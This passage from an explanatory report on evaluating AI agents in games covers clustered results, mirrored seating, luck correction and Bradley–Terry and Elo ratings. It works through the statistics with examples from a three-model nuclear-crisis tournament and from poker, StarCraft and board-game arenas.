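where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between games in the same scenario. When the claim covers only the scenarios played, R equals T and the first term disappears. When the supply of possible scenarios is practically unlimited, R/T is close to zero and the first term remains in full. Increasing V shrinks only the second term.

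Suppose an agent's true win rate averages 50 percent across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The results of games in the same scenario then have a correlation of 0.25, which gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Schedule | Games | Claim about these scenarios | Claim about scenarios of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 21 games | 21 | 9.4 | 26.7 |
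| 7 scenarios, 3 games each | 21 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 21 scenarios, 1 game each | 21 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| 7 scenarios, 30 games each | 210 | 3.0 | 9.9 |

For the general claim, 21 games in 21 scenarios are almost as good as 210 games in seven scenarios. Playing more games in the same seven scenarios could never bring the error below 9.4 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect in real evaluations. One test consisted of school mathematics problems made from templates, with several variants of each. The standard deviation of a model's score between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, tasks from the same repository were much less alike than variants of the same template, and taking 40 tasks from only two repositories raised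 the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Crisis scenarios could resemble either case, and finding out which requires playing each scenario more than once.

The choice of unit can also change the estimand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety test in which four of 328 prompts led to a failure. The exact interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive responses, and the publication did not report how many of those failed, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response.

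### What varies from one run to the next

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two games with identical settings can go differently. According to Indeed's engineering blog, outputs can vary even with this randomness set to zero, because of differences in hardware and how the provider groups requests. The result can also depend on the game's random seed, each agent's seat, and the wording of the prompt.

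The software around a model can affect results as much as the model itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran the same models in two software setups, keeping the starting seed, the seat and the opponents fixed within each scenario. In the board game Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33 percent of its opponents in one setup and 92 percent in the other. Results were better in the second setup in all six scenarios. A sign test on six scenarios gives a p-value of 0.03, or 0.125 after correcting for the study's four comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues treat the result as a reason to replicate.

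When agents compete by writing programs, results can vary between an agent's programs as well as between games. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model writes five programs that play StarCraft, with one hour for each. Each finished program plays 13 fixed opponents six times on each of three maps, for a total of 234 games. The win rates of a model's best and worst programs differed by 18 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon, 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5.

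Some of that spread is luck in the games. If five programs were equally strong and each played 234 games, the gap between the best and worst records would still average up to about 8 points. Luck can't easily explain the 18-point gap, but the other two gaps may be mostly noise. The sample for a claim about one program is its 234 games, but the sample for a claim about the model that wrote it is only five programs, and more games between the same programs would not increase that number.

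### Swapping seats and sharing seeds

In Payne's tournament, State Alpha was always the aggressor, so the effect of Alpha's profile can't be separated from the effect of being the aggressor. Each pair of models also played an odd number of open-ended games and an odd number of games with a deadline, so the two models could not play each seat equally often within either condition.

Mirrored games, in which the agents swap seats and keep the same seed, remove much of this problem. The researcher averages each agent's two results into one score, which is 1 for two wins, 0.5 for a split and 0 for two losses. The researcher then calculates the standard error from these scores, counting each pair of games as one observation.

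In a mirrored pair, two agents play the same deal twice and swap seats between games. A seat that raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points therefore helps each agent once, and the advantage cancels in the average. Luck that favours one seat also tends to cancel. An agent that wins because of a good deal is likely to lose the return game for the same reason, so its two results are negatively correlated. The design effect for a pair is 1 + ρ, where ρ is this correlation, so it is less than one. At a correlation of −0.5, 100 mirrored games estimate the win rate as precisely as 200 independent ones.

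Suppose ten mirrored pairs produce eight splits and two 2–0 wins for the same agent, for a total record of 12–8. Treating the games as independent gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for the win rate, while using the pair scores gives 6.7. A 95% interval of ±1.96 × 6.7 points is still not a sound basis for declaring a winner, because only two pairs were decisive. If the agents were equally strong, one or the other would win both decisive pairs half the time.

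Poker players call the same idea duplicate poker. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the agents play each sequence of 100 hands twice, exchanging seats and cards the second time. The cards stay the same, but the situations diverge as the agents make different choices and learn different things about each other.

With more than two players, full mirroring takes many games, so organisers usually balance the seats across the schedule. In Zhang and colleagues' arena, each participant played every board game four times from each of the three seats. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) instead shuffled the seats at random across ten poker tables of eight players. Random seating is fair on average, but a single draw may favour some players.

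Shared seeds also help when two agents play a common opponent instead of each other. The researcher then subtracts one agent's result from the other's, and the variance of the average difference over n seeds is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n

where ρ is now the correlation between the two agents' results on the same seed. A positive correlation helps here, because luck that affects both agents disappears in the subtraction. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. At zero, pairing gains nothing, and a negative correlation makes it worse than using separate seeds.

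Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, showed the gain from pairing by comparing a simulated economy with and without a basic income. Over 22 seeds, the paired 95 percent interval for the change in wealth inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1, ran from −0.052 to −0.027. The unpaired interval for the same runs was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The correlations between paired runs were unusually high, mostly above 0.9, because the seed largely determined which kind of tax policy the simulated government learned. A seed determines less of a game between language models, since it doesn't normally fix what the models write. In a simulation like Payne's, it would fix little beyond the accidents, so sharing seeds might barely reduce the variance.

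### Taking luck out of the score

Another way to reduce noise is to estimate how lucky each agent was and adjust its score. Before the games, the researcher fixes a value function, which gives a rough estimate of how good any position is for the agent. After each chance event, such as a deal, the correction is

average value over all possible outcomes − value of the outcome that occurred

If the value function estimates that an agent's cards are worth three chips more than average, the method subtracts three chips from the agent's result. Over many deals these corrections average zero, so the adjusted score is unbiased even if the value function is poor. A more accurate value function removes more of the luck.

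*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended this method to players' choices. Good poker requires some randomness, so an agent can be lucky in its own decisions as well as in its cards. If the researcher knows how likely the agent was to choose each action, AIVAT can correct for those choices in the same way. It also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held, given the same public play, and treats the seat as a chance event with its own correction.

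In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the result from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, making one adjusted hand about as informative as ten unadjusted ones. Correcting only for the cards reduced it to 21.3 chips, which cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision by about a third.

The smaller saving is more realistic when two language models play each other, because researchers seldom know a model's exact action probabilities. AIVAT can work much better if the opponent's strategy is known. *PokerSkill* (2026) used AIVAT to evaluate language models against a poker program and estimates that 5,000 adjusted hands gave as much precision as about 150,000 unadjusted ones.

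The value function has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, tuned one on 10,000 hands already played. Depending on the tuning, the same hands gave overwhelming evidence that a player was winning or that the player was losing.

### Standard errors for clustered results

If clusters remain after the games are over, the analysis can allow for them. A cluster-robust standard error does this by adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

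SE² = Σ (sum of deviations in the cluster)² / n²

Deviations in the same direction then reinforce each other. Claude's 8–4 record consists of four series of three games, one for each combination of opponent and deadline: 3–0, 3–0, 2–1 and 0–3. At its average win rate of two thirds, Claude would win two games in each series, so the deviations are 1, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 6, and the standard error is √(6/144), or 20 percentage points, compared with 13.6 if the games were independent.

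But four clusters are too few for the formula to be reliable. Grouping the games only by opponent gives a standard error of 12 points, and grouping them only by deadline gives 24. The formula also tends to underestimate the standard error, because it measures deviations from an average calculated from the same few clusters. A common adjustment for four clusters raises the standard error to 24 points and replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18. The resulting interval includes every win rate from 0 to 100 percent.

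The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that works for almost any statistic. It repeatedly resamples whole clusters instead of single results, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the middle 95 percent of those values as the interval. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs and five runs of each, these intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time. Also resampling the runs within each input made the intervals unnecessarily wide, and they contained the true value 98.9 percent of the time.

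With few clusters, the bootstrap fails for much the same reason as the formula. With two clusters of equal size, it captures on average only half the variance between clusters. With one cluster, every resample is identical. Qiu found that coverage fell to 85 percent with ten mathematics templates, 53 percent with two software repositories and zero with one. Bowyer and colleagues also found that normal-theory intervals for clustered data are too narrow in small samples.

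Zhang and colleagues had enough matches to use the bootstrap more safely. They resampled whole three-player matches, 48 for each board game, because one player's finishing place limits the places left for the others. The two leading configurations, which used the same model in different software, outranked 75.6 and 75.4 percent of their opponents. Although each had played 120 matches, the interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3 percentage points. The researchers did not resample the ten board games, so the interval applies only to those games.

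### Planning by number of sources

A tournament with few scenarios gives an unreliable estimate of the variation between them, but earlier results may help. Qiu tested whether an intraclass correlation from a pilot, or from other systems' results on the same test, could predict the precision of a new evaluation. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier coding agents predicted, to within 3 percent for a typical new agent, how concentrating 40 tasks in two or more repositories would affect precision. Results from three earlier agents predicted this nearly as well. For single-attempt scores, multiplying the width of ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to 93–98 percent.

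In Qiu's recipe, the planner first identifies the sources, such as templates, repositories or scenarios, and fixes the mix of easy and hard material. The planner then estimates the correlation from outside data, using at least 15 sources if a new pilot is necessary. Finally, the planner predicts the precision of each possible schedule and chooses one that is precise enough. The correlation differed considerably between coding agents, so a value taken from outside data is only a planning estimate.

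Fixing the mix of scenarios matters because differences between known categories can look like clustering. In Payne's tournament, scenarios with deadlines may produce similar results simply because they have deadlines. An analysis that reports results separately for scenarios with and without deadlines should estimate the correlation between games within each condition.

A six-game series between two agents can cover six scenarios once each, or three scenarios twice each with the seats swapped. The first plan can still give each agent three games in each seat, which cancels any seat advantage that is the same in every scenario. For a claim about scenarios in general, the second plan is better only if the seat advantage varies more from scenario to scenario than the agents' relative strength does.

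## How are results against different opponents combined into one rating?

An agent's win rate depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own. An agent that wins 60 percent of its games against weak opponents may be weaker than one that wins 40 percent against the best. A rating system is meant to correct for this by estimating every agent's strength at once, on a common scale, from all the games.

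### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard method gives each agent i a positive number πᵢ, its strength, and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so an agent of strength 3 is a 3-to-1 favourite against an agent of strength 1. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. With log-strengths sᵢ = ln πᵢ, the probability becomes 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so it depends only on the difference between the two log-strengths.

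Doubling every strength leaves every probability the same. The games can therefore reveal how far apart two agents are, but not where either stands in absolute terms. The analyst has to fix the zero point, for example by setting one agent or the average of all agents to zero. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is a choice of units and zero point:

rating = 400 × log₁₀ πᵢ + constant

One unit of log-strength is about 174 Elo points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64 percent chance.

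To estimate the strengths, the analyst looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and the games are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ wᵢⱼ × [ln πᵢ − ln(πᵢ + πⱼ)]

At the maximum, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note, each agent's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. No formula gives the strengths directly in general, but Zermelo found a simple iteration. It starts from any positive values and repeatedly replaces each strength with

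new πᵢ = (wins by i) / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of games between i and j. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, showed that this belongs to a wider family of algorithms in which every step raises the likelihood, and derived similar iterations for several extensions of the model. One extension multiplies an agent's strength by an extra factor when it has the favoured seat, and estimates that factor along with the strengths.

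Zermelo's iteration can be slow, though this hardly matters with three agents. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives a rearranged version that needed about 12 passes instead of 1,270 on simulated tournaments of 1,000 players. This version should update the strengths one after another, because it may never converge if all of them change at once (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*).

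### Rating the three models in the nuclear crises

In Payne's tournament, each pair of models played six games, and Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini won 8, 6 and 4 games. Zermelo's iteration starts with all strengths at 1. The first pass gives strengths of 8/(6/2 + 6/2) = 1.33 for Claude, 1 for GPT-5.2 and 0.67 for Gemini, so Claude is twice as strong as Gemini. That ratio rises to 2.37 after the second pass and 2.48 after the third, and settles at 2.55.

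The symmetry of the results also allows a direct solution. If GPT-5.2 has strength 1, Claude x and Gemini 1/x, then matching Claude's expected wins to its eight actual wins gives

6 × [x/(x + 1) + x²/(x² + 1)] = 8

which simplifies to 2x³ − x² − x − 4 = 0. The solution is x = 1.597, so the log-strengths are +0.47, 0 and −0.47. On the Elo scale, with GPT-5.2 at 1,500, Claude's rating is 1,581 and Gemini's is 1,419.

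The fitted ratings match each agent's total wins but not the result of each series. They give Claude a 72 percent chance of beating Gemini in a game, or 4.3 expected wins in six games, although it won five. They also give Claude 3.7 expected wins against GPT-5.2, although it won three. The model uses the games against GPT-5.2 as indirect evidence about how Claude and Gemini compare. Since both drew their series with GPT-5.2, this evidence brings their ratings closer together.

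The analyst estimates the uncertainty in the ratings from how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Each game between i and j contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the gap between their ratings, where p is the fitted probability that i wins. The six games between Claude and Gemini contribute 6 × 0.718 × 0.282 = 1.21, and each of the other two series contributes 1.42. Each off-diagonal entry of the information matrix is the negative of the total for that pair, and the diagonal entries are set so that each row sums to zero.

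| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.63 | −1.42 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.42 | 2.84 | −1.42 |
| Gemini | −1.21 | −1.42 | 2.63 |

This matrix has no inverse, because the data say nothing about the zero point. Fixing GPT-5.2 at zero removes its row and column, and inverting what remains gives a variance of 0.482 for Claude, the same for Gemini, and a covariance of 0.222 between them. The variance of the gap is

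0.482 + 0.482 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.520

The square root of the variance gives a standard error of 0.72, or 125 Elo points. Claude, in first place, leads Gemini, in last, by 163 points, with a 95 percent interval from −83 to +408. That interval corresponds to a 38 to 91 percent chance of Claude beating Gemini. Claude leads GPT-5.2 by 81 points, with an interval from −155 to +318.

So the tournament results do not show that the first-placed model is stronger than the last-placed one. A likelihood-ratio test of the hypothesis that all three models are equally strong gives a p-value of 0.40. These calculations assume that the 18 games are independent and use a normal approximation, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

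### Ratings that change after every game

The calculation above uses all the games at once. The original Elo system instead updates both players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the probability of winning given the current ratings, and K, often set to 32, controls how fast ratings move. This method gives recent games more weight, which suits human players because they improve and decline. It suits a fixed version of an AI model much less well, because the order of the games affects the model's rating even though its ability stays the same.

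Payne's results show how much the order of games can change the ratings. Suppose that all three models start at 1,500, K is 32, and the games within each condition follow the order of the earlier head-to-head table, with the first-named model's wins before its losses. If the open-ended games come first, Claude and GPT-5.2 both finish at about 1,520. If the games with deadlines come first, the same 18 results put Claude 74 points ahead, at 1,561 to GPT-5.2's 1,487. In both orders, Claude's lead over Gemini is much less than 163 points, because each model plays only 12 games, too few for its rating to move far from 1,500.

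*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent rankings when researchers use Elo to compare language models. Unlike Elo ratings, a Bradley–Terry fit to the complete results does not depend on the order of the games, so it is the better default for a finished tournament.

Plain Elo also doesn't measure how certain a rating is. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed for chess, adds a "rating deviation" that shrinks as players compete and grows while they are inactive. A player with a large deviation gains or loses more from each result. TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006, describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, and also handles teams and games with many players. Both systems are useful for a standing arena that agents join and leave. They still process results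 in sequence, although Glicko treats all the games in a rating period as simultaneous.

### An interval for a rating is not an interval for a gap

Leaderboards often print an interval beside each agent's rating, and readers compare agents by checking whether the intervals overlap. This can mislead in either direction because each interval's width depends on the choice of zero point. The following standard errors, in Elo points, come from the same 18 games.

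| Zero point | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini | Claude–Gemini gap if errors were independent | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 121 | 0 | 121 | 171 | 125 |
| Average of the three | 71 | 69 | 71 | 101 | 125 |

The correct standard error of the gap between Claude and Gemini is 125 points with either zero point, but calculating it requires the covariance of their ratings, which leaderboards rarely publish. If GPT-5.2 is the zero point, its rating appears perfectly certain, and any uncertainty about it passes to the other two models. Their errors are then positively correlated, so treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty of the gap. If the average rating is the zero point, the errors of Claude and Gemini are negatively correlated, because one model's rating tends to be too high when another's is too low. Assuming independence then understates the uncertainty.

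Hunter's ratings of 83 drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season, which use a version of the model for races with many entrants, are a more extreme example. The reference driver entered only one race but had a standard error of zero, while drivers who entered all 36 races had standard errors of 1.05. Most of that 1.05 must come from uncertainty about the reference driver, which cancels when comparing two drivers who entered every race. A careful report therefore gives an interval for each comparison that matters and identifies the agent or average that defines zero.

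### When an agent never loses

Claude won all six of its open-ended games, and Gemini won its only open-ended game against GPT-5.2. If the ratings place Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-5.2 third, widening the gaps between them always makes these results more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the best-fitting gaps are infinite.

The mathematician L. R. Ford stated the general condition in 1957. A unique, finite solution exists only if, for every way of dividing the agents into two groups, some agent in each group has beaten an agent in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser, a path must lead from every agent to every other. In the open-ended games, no agent beat Claude, so no path leads to it. Butler and Whelan call this case complete separation, because the fitted model assigns probability 1 to every result that occurred. In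 quasi-complete separation, it does so for only some results.

The estimated rating gap between two agents can be finite even when one wins every game of their series. Claude lost all three of its games with deadlines against GPT-5.2, but it beat Gemini twice, and Gemini beat GPT-5.2 twice. This chain of wins connects Claude to GPT-5.2, so the fit to the games with deadlines puts GPT-5.2 a finite 216 points ahead.

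Newman points out that Zermelo's iteration needs infinitely many passes to reach the right answer for an unbeaten agent. A program that stops after a fixed number of passes can therefore print, without warning, a large finite rating that depends on when it stopped. Butler and Whelan say that infinite or zero estimates are the usual reason a fit hits its iteration limit. They recommend using the paths between agents to check for separation before fitting.

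Several remedies produce finite ratings, and all of them add information that did not come from the games:

- **A prior on the strengths.** Newman puts a uniform prior on each agent's chance of beating an average agent, which has the same effect as adding one win and one loss against such an agent to every record. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, describe a version with a bell-shaped prior on the log-strengths, whose width the data help to determine.
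- **A small number of extra wins.** Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, adds the same fraction of a win to both sides of every pair that has played. An earlier method added it to every pair, including those that never met, and Yan gives an example in which the second- and third-placed agents swap when the fraction goes from 0.1 to 0.5.
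- **Firth's correction.** This adds half the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant to the log-likelihood. For a single series it has the same effect as giving each side half a win, so a 3–0 record becomes 3.5–0.5. Kosmidis (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the estimates are then always finite and that the fitted probabilities shrink towards even odds. The software that Turner and Firth, in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, describe includes this kind of fit.

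Applying them to the seven open-ended games gives very different results.

| Remedy | Claude's lead over Gemini | Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One extra win for each side of every pair | 205 | 282 |
| Half a win | 284 | 409 |
| One tenth of a win | 500 | 812 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 228 | 319 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 365 | 559 |
| Newman's prior | 309 | 455 |
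| Firth's correction | 329 | 515 |

The order is the same every time, but Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 ranges from 282 to 812 Elo points, or an 83 to 99 percent chance of winning, depending entirely on the analyst's choice. A smaller extra fraction is no more neutral, because the lead grows without limit as the fraction approaches zero. With a hundredth of a win, the lead is over 1,500 points. Yan found the same pattern in a four-agent example. As the added amount fell from 2 wins to 0.001, the order stayed the same, but the weakest agent's strength fell from a half to a two-thousandth of the strongest agent's.

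Remedies such as Newman's prior change the ratings much less when the games already satisfy Ford's condition. In the full tournament, where every model beat each rival at least once, the prior reduces the gap between Claude and Gemini only from 163 to about 144 points.

The usual intervals are also unreliable after a sweep. With Firth's correction, the interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate puts Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 between about −150 and +1,180 points. Adding a tenth of a win instead gives −234 to +1,858. The second method estimates a larger lead, yet its interval extends further below zero, because the likelihood becomes flatter as the ratings move apart. For these games, reporting the 7–0 agreement with a single order, and then the posterior under at least two stated priors, is more informative. More than one prior is useful because the data limit how small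 Claude's lead can be, but only the prior limits how large.

### Bootstrap intervals after a sweep

Many analysts bootstrap intervals for ratings by repeatedly resampling or simulating the games and refitting the model. Hunter warned that some simulated tournaments will violate Ford's condition even when the real one satisfies it. If the ratings fitted to Payne's 18 games are correct, this happens in about 1.5 percent of simulated tournaments. Those tournaments produce infinite ratings, which make the standard deviation of the simulated ratings infinite. The interval containing the middle 95 percent of simulated ratings is still finite, because fewer than 2.5 percent of them are infinite. Dropping the failed fits would make that interval too narrow.

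Hunter suggested giving every agent a tiny fraction of a win against every other before fitting, but noted that the effect on the estimates was unknown. The open-ended games show that the effect can be very large. Adding a penalty keeps the ratings finite, but if the analyst resamples games within each pairing, the intervals still have zero width, as they did for win rates after a sweep.

Even with plenty of data, a bootstrap interval covers only the kinds of variation it resamples. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) rated successive versions of story-writing models by having an AI judge compare their stories. To get intervals for rating gaps, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov resampled the stored comparisons and refitted a lightly penalised Bradley–Terry model. They caution that these intervals leave out the uncertainty from writing new stories, retraining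 the models, or changing the random seed, the zero point or the tournament's design. The intervals also do not allow for arbitrary dependence between comparisons that share a prompt or a story.

### Games that can end in a draw

The basic model assumes that each game ends in a win or a loss. Counting a draw as half a win for each side violates that assumption, but it is simple, and Butler and Whelan say it can work well for estimating strengths. Two extensions instead give draws their own probability.

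In Roger Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are in the ratio

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

where a larger ν means more draws. Among games that do have a winner, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed another version in 1967, in which i wins with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + θπⱼ), j wins with probability πⱼ/(θπᵢ + πⱼ), and the remaining probability goes to a draw. The idea is that a judge perceives the difference in log-strength with some error and declares a draw if it seems smaller than ln θ. Both models make draws most likely between equal agents.

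The choice of draw model affects the rating. In the earlier example of five wins, six draws and one loss against a single opponent, counting draws as half-wins gives odds of 8 to 4 and a lead of 120 Elo points. The Rao–Kupper model gives 179 points, and Davidson's, which ignores the draws here, gives 280. Both models with a draw parameter fit the record perfectly, so these games can't show which is right. A 280-point lead means something different in each model, so ratings from different draw models should not share a table.

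If the agent had five wins, one draw and no losses, its lead would be 417 points if draws counted as half-wins, but infinite under both of the other models. For the purposes of Ford's condition, a draw connects two agents only if the scoring rule counts it as part of a win.

Large datasets can reveal when a draw model fits badly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted two draw models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public arena for comparing language models. With a single draw parameter, the errors for ties exceeded 10 percent. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of language models reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. A tournament with a few dozen games has too little data to estimate so many parameters, so counting each draw as half a win is a reasonable default.

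### How a rating can disagree with a count of wins

In a balanced round robin without draws, the Bradley–Terry model ranks agents in order of games won. Each pair of agents plays the same number of games, so a higher-rated agent has more expected wins, and fitting the model makes each agent's expected wins equal its actual wins. The model also provides a rating scale and a measure of uncertainty.

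Win percentage and rating can rank agents differently when the schedule is unbalanced. Suppose that agent E beats H 8–2, agent F loses to G 4–6, and G beats H 9–1. E has won 80 percent of its games and F only 40 percent, but E played only the weak H, while F lost narrowly to the much stronger G. The model puts G 382 points above H, F 70 points below G, and E 241 points above H, so F is rated 70 points higher than E. Correcting for opponents' strength is the main reason to use a rating. But E and F never met, so their comparison depends on a chain of three series, and the standard error of the 70-point lead is about 255 points.

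They can also differ in a balanced tournament if the organisers count series won instead of games won. In the next example, each pair plays six games.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Games won | Series won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 2–4 | – | 6–0 | 6–0 | 14 | 2 |
| C | 2–4 | 0–6 | – | 3–3 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 2–4 | 0–6 | 3–3 | – | 5 | 0 |

A wins all three of its series, including the one against B, but the Bradley–Terry model rates B 75 points higher because B won more games in total. Counting series wins treats 4–2 the same as 6–0, even though two equally strong agents would produce a score of 4–2 or wider about 69 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses the margins, but it also assumes that beating weak agents heavily is evidence of being able to beat strong ones.

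In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens and held a round robin among 50 of them. The agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat almost everyone. Organisers should count games won if they want the best average result against this field, and opponents beaten if they want an agent that is favoured against as many opponents as possible.

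## What if no single ranking fits the results?

Rating every agent on a single scale assumes that relative strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. These results form a cycle, so every ranking of the three gets at least one pair wrong.

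Agents with different styles can form a cycle too. Imagine three agents that play a strategy game like StarCraft: Rusher attacks early, Expander builds its economy first, and Defender fortifies its base. An early attack usually destroys Expander but fails against Defender's fortifications, while Expander outgrows Defender if nobody attacks it. Suppose their true win rates are as follows, with each row giving one agent's results.

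| | vs Rusher | vs Expander | vs Defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | – | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Expander | 20% | – | 70% | 45% |
| Defender | 60% | 30% | – | 45% |

The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a single strength, rates Rusher 70 Elo points above the other two, which tie. It predicts that Rusher will win 60 percent of its games against Defender, but its true win rate is 40 percent. More games would not correct this error, because these ratings already come from the true win rates.

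### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split any table of win rates into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The calculation uses log-odds, given here in Elo points. Rusher leads Expander by 241 points, Expander leads Defender by 147, and Defender leads Rusher by 70. These leads add up to 458 points. If ratings could reproduce the win rates exactly, the sum would be zero, because the cycle starts and ends with the same agent.

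A third of that total, 153 points, is the cyclic part of each lead. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 88, −6 and −82 points, which add up to zero and so define a ranking. Rusher is 88 points above Expander and 82 above Defender. These gaps differ a little from the Bradley–Terry ones because they average log-odds instead of win rates. The cyclic part is larger than any gap, so an agent's chances depend more on which opponent it meets than on its place in the ranking.

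*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as typically hybrid, with both a transitive and a cyclic part. The cyclic part can vary in more ways as agents are added. Ten agents have 45 pairings but only nine independent rating gaps, which leaves 36 numbers that ratings cannot represent.

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, keeps the rating r and adds at least two numbers, a and b, to describe each agent's style:

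log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

The term in brackets can favour Rusher over Expander, Expander over Defender and Defender over Rusher all at once. Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for eight Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70 percent of the time. The policy version always beat the program Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60 percent of the time. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right favourite in all three of these pairings, and Elo did so in one.

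The method assumes that a few style numbers can explain most of the cyclic part. With only three agents, it fits any results perfectly, including any part due to luck, so it is of little use in a tournament like Payne's.

### Scores that allow for cycles

Nash averaging, from the same paper, starts with an imaginary contest between two managers. Each secretly picks an agent, and each manager's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can gain by changing how often they pick each agent. In the example, both managers pick Defender 53 percent of the time, Rusher 32 percent and Expander 15 percent at equilibrium. An agent's score is its average log-odds against this mix. All three agents score zero, so they tie. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

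This approach suits someone who expects opponents to exploit any weakness. It is less suitable for small samples, because a small change in the results can shift the equilibrium sharply. If Defender's win rate against Rusher drops from just above 50 percent to just below, Rusher's share jumps from 38 to 100 percent. In Payne's tournament, Nash averaging ties Claude with GPT-5.2, because their series ended 3–3 and neither lost its series against Gemini. If Claude had won one more of its six games against GPT-5.2, it would have received all the weight.

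α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, is based on evolution. In its simplest version, every member of a population of size m uses the same agent, until one member switches to another. If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the old agent's by d when they meet, it takes over the population with probability

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. When α is large, as it usually is, a better agent almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. A 51 percent win rate then counts the same as a 99 percent win rate, and Rusher, Expander and Defender each score one third. The method also works for games with many players or unequal roles, where Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute.

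Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games α-Rank needs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the large-α ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ when every pairing has more than

(8/Δ²) × ln(2SK/δ)

games, where Δ is the smallest payoff difference that matters, K is the number of players in a game and S is the number of possible line-ups. In the example, Δ is 0.2, K is 2 and S is 9, so a 95 percent guarantee takes about 1,316 games per pairing. This is a worst-case bound, and Rowland and colleagues reduce the cost by no longer sampling comparisons that are already clear.

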